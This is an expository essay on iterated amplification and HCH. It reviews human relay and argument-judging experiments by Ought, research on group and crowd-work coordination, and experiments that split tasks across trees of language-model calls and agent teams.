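Calculations can show how a given error rate affects a tree, but not what the error rate is or how people behave inside the tree. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran experiments with people as the nodes. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, wrote that the goal was to learn whether amplification, debate and related approaches are viable, and that the experiments involved no machine learning.

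### Ten minutes and a page of notes

The relay experiments used puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a short program. One programmer worked on a puzzle for about ten minutes, wrote notes in a shared document and left. The next programmer read the notes and did the same, and so on until somebody had the answer.

Some steps suited this format. One puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. One of the people involved explains in the comments on *solving math problems by relay* that somebody could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

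Much of the rest went badly. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and a harsh critic of amplification, passed on one participant's account, in which people spent their turns catching up with the document, repeated one another's work and added little. Eventually someone, supposedly the same person most of the time, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in one turn. The account is second-hand and gives no count of puzzles tried or solved, though Wentworth thought it matched the official write-up.

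Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted much of this before anyone played. He guessed that one hard puzzle would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him, which meant over 250 hours and 1,500 people. Even then, he suspected that nobody would solve it unless an expert joined who could do it alone in under ten minutes. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible, since the fifth person might ignore the first four, work out a method and explain it, and later people could write the program.

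The time limit matters so much because each person has to use some of it to catch up. Suppose reading the notes takes eight of the ten minutes. If no work is lost, a 45-minute puzzle needs 23 people. If reading takes all ten minutes, no number of people is enough. Shah said he would have been much more optimistic with 30 minutes each, even on somewhat harder puzzles.

A relay is also a poor imitation of a tree. A programmer who needed a primality test couldn't ask a helper for one and wait for the reply, but had to write a note and hope that someone acted on it. The participants were also different people, so a long enough relay was likely to include someone who found the puzzle easy. If one programmer in 20 can solve a puzzle alone in ten minutes, a relay of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one who can. A tree made of copies of any of the other 19 would include no one who can, so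 a relay's success may depend more on who signed up than on how well the notes worked.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought then switched from having participants divide the work of solving a problem to having them divide the work of checking an expert's answer. At one stage, more than 60 people took part, for a total of over 150 hours a week. Checking is a more modest goal, but it may be enough to train a model, because the overseer only has to judge which answers deserve a reward. It also means that an expert decides how to split the work.

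*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes an experiment on Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. The expert had to be at least 90% sure the claim was true or at least 90% sure it was false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using a few subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

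The judges never saw the review. One judge might see the main claim and the subclaims, and say how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Another might see one subclaim and its quotations, and say how likely the subclaim was given the quotations. An argument passed only if the judges thought every step was likely to be valid. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers had to choose how to combine their answers.

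The analysis covers 49 reviews, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and 2,722 judgments. Ought first checked that people couldn't guess the answers from the claims alone. Participants were right about 20 of the 51 claims in the full set, slightly fewer than the 25 or so expected from random guessing.

With the full arguments, the judges did only a little better than chance. Under the settings most favourable to them, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so 34 of their 49 verdicts were correct. Calling every claim false would have given 25 correct verdicts. The favourable settings, which Ought chose after seeing the data, took roughly the most sceptical judge's figure for each step and rejected the argument if any figure was below 23%. With a more ordinary rule, which used the 25th percentile of the judges' figures and a threshold of 50%, the judges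 accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

Deeper arguments didn't clearly help either. When judges saw only the main claim with quotations for and against it, the best settings gave 65% accuracy, versus 69% with subclaims. Ought doesn't treat this as a real difference. The judges who judged the main claim against its subclaims also had somewhat more text to read than those in the simpler version.

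The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and for most steps the average judge thought the claim was more likely true than not, even when the expert had made it up. Unreliable judgments are a problem for weakest-link scoring, where wrongly rejecting one step means rejecting a sound argument. Ought hoped eventually to use arguments five levels deep. With three subclaims under each claim, that comes to 121 steps, the same size as the tree in the earlier error calculations, so wrongly rejecting just 1% of sound steps would cause about 70% of sound arguments to be rejected. At the 7.5 judgments per step that Ought collected for its larger trees, evaluating one claim about a page of film criticism would also take about 900 judgments.

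### Why the judges went wrong

Ought reviewed the nine false claims that the judges accepted under the ordinary rule. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread abroad despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements, that its politics caused a stir, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spreading. None of them connected the reviewer's excitement to the politics, and the reviewer was in fact excited by the film's artistic approach to history.

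A sharper judge might have spotted that gap. But the second expert could reply only with quotations from the review, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing. In another case, the claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations used the words "kids" and "brats" for them. The rest of the review suggests that the critic meant immature people in their twenties, one of whom has finished college. But these clues were scattered across about 5,000 characters, and the quotations were limited to about 200.

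The judges rejected 12 true claims, and mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially to eight of those rejections. Some experts made an intermediate claim too specific, and others picked a main claim that wasn't clearly true. Six reviews made their point too indirectly for a small argument to capture. One paragraph described a woman's run of bad luck, including a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole shows that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence does, so the problem is the same as with the translator's feel for a sentence.

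Ought's write-up attributes the modest results to the judges, the people who wrote the arguments, and the format. It doesn't compare stronger judges with weaker ones, so it doesn't show how much a better base human would have helped. Ought's employees wrote the claims knowing what the experiment was for, and they chose claims that suited short arguments. These claims were probably easier to break into parts than the questions a real overseer would face, which makes the results less encouraging.

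Ought planned to try clearer instructions, larger trees and rebuttals that could include new claims. It later used language models as the nodes. Wentworth recalled that when he asked Christiano in 2019 what he would do if the experiments failed, Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research. Three years later, Wentworth thought Christiano had more or less done so.

### A limit of the method or of the participants

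Wentworth considers the results unsurprising, because companies run this experiment every day. People have known for centuries that a business owner and a lawyer together write a worse contract than an owner who knows the law. Solving such problems pays well, yet nobody has a general solution. He thinks coordination and good interfaces between people are scarce, and that a tree of copies would be short of both.

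A commenter who had worked on hardware teams similarly said that ten engineers can design something better than any of them could alone, but only by explaining things to each other until they largely understand the same project. The best solution to a laser problem may be in the software, and someone who knows only about lasers won't see that. He expected the project to collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

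Wei Dai, though sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth was overconfident. He argued that, in economic theory, most of the waste in organisations comes from people having different interests, and copies of one person don't compete for promotion. HCH also has unlimited labour, so it can use detailed, labour-intensive coordination. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who seemed to want the same thing, and they still had many coordination problems.

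One participant supported this with a story from a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted each other completely, but they spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. Most of the negotiation disappeared when they switched to a price, a dollar to the house for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Nobody's goals had changed, but each person could now see how much of a burden their plans put on the others, which had been hard to work out. Copies of one person would have the same difficulty whenever one copy knew something that another didn't, and free labour could help only if the right copy knew what to ask.

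Shah was also hopeful because one model fills every node, so developers only have to work out good instructions once, whereas every employee in a company has to learn them separately. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if the scheme depends on such instructions, testing them on people should be a high priority. Shah also pointed out that after 100 rounds with two subquestions each, amplification approximates an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ members, which could work in ways no human organisation can. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that nobody had given a reason to expect this trend to reverse at some enormous size.

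They also disagreed about what Ought had been testing. Shah remembered Ought as looking for the cases most likely to break the method, so he learned little from the failure. A participant in a related discussion went further and said that amplification might work even if nobody could ever show people with limited time solving the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. That may be true, but it means that human experiments could provide evidence for the scheme but hardly any against it.

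Wentworth thought a tree of copies of himself would do fine, mainly because they wouldn't use very many copies, and he expected a small team of them to do much better than he does alone. He was far more pessimistic about the vast majority of other people. But he distrusted his own answer, since most people probably believe that an organisation made of themselves would avoid the usual failures, and most of them must be wrong. Shah was similarly hopeful about a team of Shahs, provided they had time to get used to a set of instructions and improve it. So even Wentworth, the scheme's fiercest critic, seems to think that the choice of person matters a great deal, at least for small teams.

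Another commenter noted that the base human could be a team, such as Wentworth, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Dai together. A team would have some of the variety that copies of one person lack, and perhaps the overlapping understanding that the hardware engineer described, if its members had time to talk.

### Who writes the split

Researchers who study crowd work, in which many people do small paid jobs online, have faced the same problem for practical reasons. The usual method is a workflow, a fixed sequence of small steps designed in advance. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that these workflows constrain complex work. 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, a reader's summary of the paper, explains that workers couldn't switch to a better plan even when they had found one. Because each person could finish their own step alone,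 they also thought about that step rather than the final product. Teams with defined roles could talk and change course together.

This counts against the safest version of Saunders's manual, in which Alice's team decides every split beforehand and Bob only applies it. Bob may be the first to see that a split doesn't suit his case, and he needs to be allowed to change it. According to 1Cademy, Retelny and colleagues recommended letting workers design their own workflows and treat them as drafts to edit. This resembles Ought's variant in which copies return to old notes and revise them, except that the workers would also communicate freely.

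Letting workers decide how to split a task creates a different problem, which appeared in a research system called Turkomatic. Turkomatic asked crowd workers to break a task into parts, solve the parts, and break down any that were still too large. Of the crowd-work systems here, it is the closest to a tree of people. 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows* summarizes the results: unsupervised workers had trouble planning, but planning succeeded on an interesting range of tasks when the researchers recruited more knowledgeable workers, or when the person who wanted the work could review and edit it along the way.

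The researchers tested these remedies by repeating earlier tasks, such as writing an essay and creating a blog, once with an expert crowd recruited at the University of California, Berkeley, and once with workers from Mechanical Turk. 1Cademy describes both experiments as informal, so they can't show how much expertise helps. They suggest that expertise helps largely by improving how the task is divided, and that someone else can provide some of that benefit by correcting the plan.

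Workers' skill also couldn't replace the requester's knowledge of what they wanted. 1Cademy notes that without the requester, workers had to design the plan with only a limited idea of that person's wishes. Some workers joined a task that had already gone off track and tried to repair it. In several cases, according to 1Cademy, workers who were unhappy with the plan they inherited emailed the researchers to suggest improvements. A copy deep in a tree can't do that unless the scheme gives it a way to send complaints back up. A more able copy would notice more of these problems but would have no better way to report them.

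Michael Bernstein's group also let a leader divide the work and revise the division. In these "flash organisations", a leader from outside the research team hired online experts as needed and changed the team's structure as the work developed. One leader was a medical resident who wanted an app for ambulance crews (Bernstein, 2017). Over about six weeks, three flash organisations completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours of work, producing apps, web applications and illustrated card decks. New workers joined within 14 minutes on average.

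An average task therefore took about five hours, or 30 relay turns, and the workers were specialists who could see much of the project. The results show that strangers can divide up open-ended work if a capable person keeps track of the goal and can change the plan, but not that the work would still succeed if split into ten-minute pieces. In a smaller field experiment, Mechanical Turk workers alternated between choosing a high-level goal for a short story and breaking that goal into small edits. Their stories were better than those by workers who simply took turns improving the draft, so very short tasks may be workable if somebody regularly reconsiders the purpose of the whole.

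### Whether abler people make abler groups

If the person who plans the work matters this much, groups of more capable people should do better, though psychologists disagree about how much. The dispute began when Anita Woolley and colleagues gave groups a variety of tasks and found that groups that did well on one tended to do well on the others, as individuals do on intelligence tests. *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010) calls this general ability the group's *c* factor and reports that it wasn't strongly correlated with the average or highest intelligence of the members.

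Harvard Kennedy School's *Evidence from a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* describes two studies that randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups. In the first, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours. The second had 152 groups of two to five people. The tasks included puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* notes that the collective intelligence factor, *c*, accounted for 43% of the differences between groups across tasks, about as much as the corresponding factor typically accounts for in individuals.

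Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, tested the same idea on 312 people in three studies and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. By their account, members' IQ explained only 3% of the variance in group performance in Woolley's work but about 80% in theirs. They also found no support for the idea that groups do better when they include more women or when members take turns to speak. If one group's members are a standard deviation abler than another's, the abler group would be expected to do about 0.17 standard deviations better if IQ explains 3% of the variance, and about 0.89 better if it explains 80%.

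*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The way a group worked together best predicted its collective intelligence, followed by the members' individual skill and then the make-up of the group. Carnegie Mellon University described group process as about twice as important as individual skill. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent assessment of her earlier work, though it gives ability a larger role than the 2010 figures did.

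| Study | Sample | Weight of members' ability |
|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues, 2010 | 699 people, 192 groups | About 3% of variance, as Bates and Gupta report it |
| Bates and Gupta | 312 people, three studies | About 80% of variance |
| Riedl and colleagues | 5,279 people, 1,356 groups | About half as important as group process |

Other reviews make the *c* factor look less impressive. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that across 857 groups it correlated only 0.26 with performance on separate tasks. They also found that most studies hadn't controlled for members' own intelligence, and those that had covered just 366 groups. *High-performing teams* reports no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, social perceptiveness or the share of women. It also cites an average correlation of 0.31 between members' intelligence and group performance,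 or about 10% of the variance. That is far closer to Woolley's figure than to Bates and Gupta's.

The dispute hasn't ended. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the same 22 studies and found that collective intelligence is better described as three related abilities, for memory, attention and reasoning. A single figure for the share of variance explained by members' ability may therefore average over different effects. For example, someone who improves a group's reasoning might add little to its memory.

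### Talking groups and trees of copies

All these groups consisted of different people who could talk as much as they liked about a task they could all see, which makes them very unlike HCH. Randomly formed groups differ less in ability than individuals do, because strong and weak members average out. In groups of four, the standard deviation of average IQ is half that of individual IQ. Every member of a tree of copies has the same IQ, so nothing averages out, and the variance due to ability would be four times as large. If everything else stayed the same, ability's share of the variance would rise from 3% to about 11%, or from 10% to about 31%.

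Some things that help human groups would also matter less in a tree. Copies in weak HCH don't take turns to speak, and a person is presumably fairly good at reading messages from themselves. Other parts of the process would matter more, because the base human, or whoever trained them, decides who asks what. If process counts for twice as much as skill in ordinary groups, a better base human might improve HCH mostly by improving its process.

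LSE's *Do groups of smart people perform better*, a summary of research on groups that work together online, gives another reason to expect ability to matter in a tree. It concludes that having intelligent members isn't enough for a group to perform well, except on tasks such as brainstorming that need no consensus. Copies at the bottom of a tree don't need consensus either, since each answers its own question, so their individual ability should directly affect their answers. The copies above them have to reconcile those answers, but each does so alone.

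The evidence is weakest on the conditions that make HCH unusual. The psychologists' groups had up to five hours and a shared view of the task, while Ought's judges saw a few hundred characters and could not ask anyone questions. Nobody in either kind of experiment worked with copies of themselves. The closest feasible test would give Ought's arguments to two panels, one of ordinary participants and one of people who had already proved good at judging single steps. It would measure whether members of the second panel made fewer mistakes or only disagreed less with each other.

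## Language models as the nodes

A comparison of better and worse judges would still involve different people, whereas HCH consists of copies of one person. Language models allow a cleaner test because researchers can run exact copies of a model through a fixed tree of questions, then swap in a weaker or stronger model and see what changes. They can also put a strong model at the top of the tree and weak ones below it, or the reverse.

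### Early experiments with a fixed split

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy tasks, with a short hard-coded program in place of the human. In one task, the model in training, X, received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to predict an item's position after up to 63 shuffles. To find an item's position after 13 shuffles, the program queried X for its position after six, then queried it for where an item in that position would be after six more, and looked up the last shuffle itself. X's answers were random at first. It soon learned to answer questions about two and three shuffles, which the program could work out without X, and then the longer questions that build on them.

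The program answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained that way, using about twice the computation per question. The program resembled a base human who always splits a question perfectly but has hardly any other ability, and that was enough for these tasks. Christiano and colleagues point out that these results give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks.

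In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of novels, then to summarise the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People who hadn't read the whole book could judge the model's work quickly. The final summaries matched human-written ones for about 5% of books. One weakness is that they split each book by page order, so a copy that summarises chapter 2 of a detective story can't know that the gardener it leaves out will turn out to be the murderer in chapter 30.

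Some of a tree's gains come from the model's failure to combine facts it knows. In 2022 Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often failed questions that combined two facts even when they knew both. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms this "compositionality gap" in newer models. One of its tasks gives the title of a book and asks when the author was born. The gap is the share of cases in which the model can get from the title to the author and from the author to the year, but not from the title to the year. Suppose a model knows both facts for 60 books out of 100 and answers the combined question correctly for only 45 of those. The gap is 15%, and a tree that asks the two questions in turn gets the other 15 right. If a stronger model could combine the facts by itself, the tree would add nothing on this task.

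*Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes how a developer can improve a split by hand. The developer starts with a trivial split for answering questions about scientific papers, compares its answers with the correct ones, finds the step that failed, changes that step or splits it further, and repeats. The resulting splits helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long texts. The method is close to Saunders's picture of a team that tests and revises the manual while Bob only applies it.

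### A million moves without an error

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle gives a striking demonstration of weak nodes. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, and the player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Language models that try to write out the whole solution usually succeed with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate falls to zero. A model that makes one mistake in every thousand moves has essentially no chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle.

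*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a separate model call for each move. Each call receives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy, and returns the next move and the new position. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if it wasn't the disk just moved, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. No call needs the history of the puzzle, so the millionth call has no more to read than the first. Ought's programmers, by contrast, had more and more to read because their shared notes kept growing.

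The system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the chance that a single call gets the move right. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to one alternative, and then

chance that the right move wins = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ]

If p is 99.9%, requiring a lead of two votes leaves about a one in a million chance of error per move, so the whole run succeeds only about 35% of the time. Requiring a lead of three raises this to about 99.9%. Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so the system needs about k / (2p − 1) calls per move. The table applies the formulas to the 20-disk puzzle, with k large enough for at least a 95% chance of a perfect run.

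| Accuracy of one call (p) | Lead needed (k) | Calls per move | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 million |
| 99% | 4 | 4 | 4 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 10 million |
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 220 million |
| 50% or less | no lead is enough | – | – |

A model that is 90% accurate makes a hundred times as many errors as one that is 99.9% accurate, but it needs only about three times as many calls. So the weaker model is the better choice if it costs less than about a third as much per call. A model that is less than 50% accurate can't do the job however many calls it makes, because the wrong answer tends to win. This is an example of the kind of threshold Christiano hopes for, but only for a single, fully specified step.

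The size of each step matters too. If each call makes m moves, and c is the price of one move, then for a puzzle of s moves

total cost ≈ c × s × k / [pᵐ⁻¹ × (2p − 1)]

The term pᵐ⁻¹ appears because a vote counts towards the right answer only if all m moves are right. At 99% accuracy per move, giving each call 100 moves instead of one roughly doubles the cost, and giving it 1,000 moves multiplies the cost by about 17,000.

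Meyerson and colleagues used these formulas to choose a model before the full run. Of the commercial models they tested, o3-mini made the fewest mistakes and gpt-4.1-nano was the cheapest per word, but gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, had by far the lowest expected cost. It solved the puzzle without an error. A more expensive model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake, because the system needs at least one call for every move.

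The formulas assume that errors are independent, and this was nearly true. In a trial of 10,000 moves, two runs of gpt-4.1-mini never failed on the same move. In the full run, however, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers the model read one of the lists from the wrong end, treating disk 14 as the top disk on a peg where disk 2 was on top. The system reduced such shared errors by discarding any answer that was unusually long or in the wrong format, since both were signs of faulty reasoning.

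The authors deliberately supplied both the split and the strategy, to separate a model's ability to carry out instructions from its ability to find a plan. Models could have found this strategy themselves, since it is the one they most often suggest when asked. But a programmer could write it in a few lines of code, and each call is in the position of the patient twelve-year-old with a table of rules. The result is good evidence that weak nodes can reliably follow a very long program, but little evidence about whether they could discover one.

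In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, the models also worked out how to split the problem. Some copies of gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the simpler problems. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and 95% of the products of two six-digit numbers. However, children already learn a way to split multiplication in school. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be split this way, or whether finding the split would take too much computation.

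### Models that decide how to split

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives the model more freedom. The top model is told only how long its input text is and how it begins. The text is stored as a variable, and the model can write programs that look at parts of it or send those parts to other models. The variable works much like a pointer in meta-execution, though the model isn't limited to a few words at a time. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a related design in which each copy sees only its own subproblem and returns only an answer, as in weak HCH.

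Zhang and colleagues ran their system with two different models at the top level, OpenAI's GPT-5 and the weaker open model Qwen3-Coder, and varied how many levels of helpers each could use. GPT-5's helpers were copies of the cheaper GPT-5-mini. The table shows scores out of 100 on two tasks. The classification task requires labeling nearly every entry in a long list and combining the labels, and the pairs task requires comparing nearly every pair of entries.

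| Setup | GPT-5, classification | Qwen3-Coder, classification | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole text | 44 | 36 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Text as a variable, no helpers | 36 | 43.5 | 43.9 | 17.3 |
| One level of helpers | 56 | 48 | 58 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 26 | 65.5 | 19 |
| Three levels | 58 | 32 | 76 | 21.1 |

This is close to the experiment that could distinguish a universality threshold from a series of ceilings, in which researchers add levels to trees with a stronger and a weaker base. On the pairs task, GPT-5 kept improving with each level, while Qwen3-Coder stopped improving after one. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors in the programs it wrote, as did its helpers when they could write programs of their own. The weaker base was therefore limited by its error rate, which training might improve, rather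 than by a ceiling on the ideas it could reach. On a third task, searching 1,000 documents, Qwen3-Coder's score rose from about 45 to 68 with a second level of helpers. The pairs task had only 20 questions and the classification task 50, so small differences between rows are weak evidence.

The same work shows how much the recursive setup depends on knowing how to split a problem. On a set of hard reasoning problems with interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% by itself, 50.6% with the recursive setup, and 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints on how to break the problems down. The hints mattered most in computer science and mathematics, where the recursive setup alone lowered the score from 40.4% to 11% and from 26% to 5.6%, respectively. Adding the hints raised the scores to 46% and 32%.

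Models can also learn this skill from other models. Zhang and colleagues trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of Qwen3-Coder using the recursive setup on unrelated tasks. The small model's scores on the four main tasks rose by a median of 28%. They trained it mainly for the top model's role, on the theory that a good helper is roughly the same as a good general reasoner. This result is encouraging for training Bob by example, at least when a better splitter can provide the examples.

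### When a team beats a single agent

In the work on puzzles and long texts, the split suited the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested tasks that a split may not suit. They used agents, which are language models that repeatedly take actions, such as searching the web, and respond to the results. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their outputs. Centralised teams had a lead agent who assigned tasks and checked results, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams combined a lead agent with debate. The comparison covered six benchmarks and nine models from three companies, for 260 combinations in all.

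The gains and losses were large, but the average change was −0.3%. The table lists the benchmarks in order of the single agent's score. Changes are relative to that score, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +81%.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
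| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news, another can read company filings, and a third can assess the effects on operations, without needing to know what the others have found. Crafting an item in Minecraft, however, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A lead agent would assign one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. The agents then used much of their budget on messages about a job that a single agent could finish in three turns.

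Kim and colleagues conclude that teams of agents bring diminishing or negative returns once a single agent scores above about 45%. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. The term in their model that survives the strictest checks shows only that scores are higher on tasks where a single agent does well. The term for the saturation effect itself, which combines the single agent's score with the number of agents, is only suggestive after they correct for testing many terms at once. They get the 45% figure by dividing a coefficient they can't distinguish from zero by the coefficient of that saturation term.

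The 45% rule has some separate support, because it matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks. But in the table, the rule is a poor guide below the threshold. A single agent did about equally well on command-line tasks and financial analysis, yet every kind of team did much better than a single agent on financial analysis, while a centralised team did 19% worse on command-line tasks. Whether the work divides well seems to matter more than how hard it is.

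Errors spread most in teams where nobody checked anything. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produced while working, and don't measure the increase in wrong answers. On average across the benchmarks, independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, which is about 1.2 times as often. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. The ranking supports the earlier point that a parent that catches its helpers' mistakes matters a great deal, but the amplification figures exaggerate the effect on final answers.

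These comparisons are also stricter than amplification requires. Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total budget of text as a single agent, so adding agents left each one less text to think with. HCH gives every copy its full allowance, however many there are. In practice, developers have to pay for the copies. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built web applications together, each processed the least text in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams as coordination came to dominate. The paper measures cost but not the quality of the applications.

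### Stronger planners or stronger workers

In iterated amplification, the human is the planner and copies of the current model are the workers, so it would help to know whose ability matters more.

Kim and colleagues tested this on the web research benchmark by mixing strong and weak models from the same company, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. For all three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), a weak lead agent with strong workers did better than a strong lead agent with weak workers. With Anthropic's models, a weak leader with strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% for an all-strong team. OpenAI's and Google's mixed teams did worse than their all-strong teams. In a wider set of mixtures, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than all-strong ones.

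This is only one benchmark, and it may favour strong workers, because dividing up a web search is fairly easy and the workers have the harder job of judging whether a page answers the question. Centralised teams also did no better than single agents on this benchmark, so a strong leader had little to add. By contrast, on the reasoning problems in Zhang and colleagues' work, better advice about how to split the problem raised the score by 15 percentage points with the same model.

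*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested every pairing of three models, GPT 4.1-mini, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with one model planning web tasks and one carrying them out. Pairs of different models generally did better than a model paired with itself. This suggests that planning and execution are different skills, though it doesn't show which role needs the stronger model. If planning and execution are also different skills in people, a tree of copies of one person would be at a disadvantage, because the best planner available may not be the best worker.

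A planner can also be good at planning in general but choose the wrong kind of plan for a task. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) note that a system can fail either by departing from a good plan or by faithfully carrying out a bad one. They asked models to choose one of four ways of planning, such as fixing all the steps in advance or searching among alternatives, and then had a matching program enforce the choice. This largely stopped models from departing from their plans. The models still didn't reliably choose the best way to plan, although worked examples helped some of them on some tasks. Failures to follow a plan seem easier to fix than failures to choose the right kind of plan.

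If workers do matter more than coordinators in general, the base human's ability would matter less in later rounds of amplification than it seems to. The human would coordinate helpers that are already more capable, and a mediocre coordinator might not limit them much. But the helpers learned from the human's earlier work, so a weak human could still limit them in the first few rounds. None of these experiments trained a model over several rounds, so none measured that effect.

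### How far a good split can replace able nodes

The million-move run shows that weak nodes can replace strong ones when someone has already found a good way to split the task. Finding the split takes intelligence only once, and copies of a cheap model can then apply it a million times. But most questions that people would want to ask such a system need a new split, and their parts need further splits.

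Not every node has to be highly capable. In a tree where each node above the bottom asks three subquestions, about a third of the nodes split questions and the rest only answer them. If each asks ten, only about a tenth split questions. Developers could use a strong model, or an expensive expert, for that tenth and weak models for the rest, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. This works only if the pieces at the bottom are small enough for the weak models to get right more than half the time, with few shared errors. A strong planner can make the pieces smaller, but each extra split is another chance to make a mistake or lose information that the pieces need.

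### Whether the advantage shrinks as models improve

On a fixed task, splitting the work should help less as models improve. A better model closes some of the compositionality gap by itself, can handle longer texts and makes fewer mistakes for a checker to catch. The saturation effect that Kim and colleagues report fits this, though the evidence for it is weak. When they varied team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while a debating team of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

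But better models are also better at using helpers. On the pairs task, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder both scored 0.1 when they read the whole text. With helpers, GPT-5 scored 76 and Qwen3-Coder scored 23. So as models improve, a tree helps less on tasks that a single model can nearly do, but can help more on tasks that no single model can do. Amplification is meant for these harder tasks, which change with each generation of models.

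Amplification can also work with a small advantage. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten agents together do only 10% better than one, their answers still provide a useful signal for training the next model. The agents can work one after another, and they don't need to be efficient. A team that beats a single agent only by using ten times the computation would fail Kim and colleagues' test but meet this requirement. However, the team must do better than a single agent, and on the Minecraft tasks every kind of team did worse, so training a model to copy those teams would have made it worse at the task.

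### Questions with an answer key

These results come almost entirely from tasks with known answers. Meyerson and colleagues estimated p by comparing sample moves with the correct ones, then used p to choose the model and the number of votes. Without correct answers to compare against, they wouldn't know whether p was above a half. If it was below a half, extra votes would make the wrong answer more likely to win, and this would look the same as a tree becoming more certain of the truth.

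The developer in *Iterated Decomposition* also needed correct answers to find out which step had failed. Without them, the developer can still read the steps and judge whether they look sensible. That may be enough when a mistake shows up within a single step, like an illegal move in the Towers of Hanoi. It is less useful when every step is fine but the plan is wrong, or when no question covered an important consideration. In Ought's film reviews, the judges mostly failed to notice when evidence was missing.

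Book summaries are closer to the questions that amplification is meant for, since a novel has no single correct summary. But people can read a novel and write their own summary to compare with the model's. Nobody can do the same for a fifty-year economic plan, or for a proof that a new AI system is safe. If a tree of models scores well on financial analysis, its nodes can divide up that kind of work, which is some reason to expect the tree to handle similar questions whose answers aren't known. This evidence becomes weaker as the questions become less like the ones the tree was tested on.

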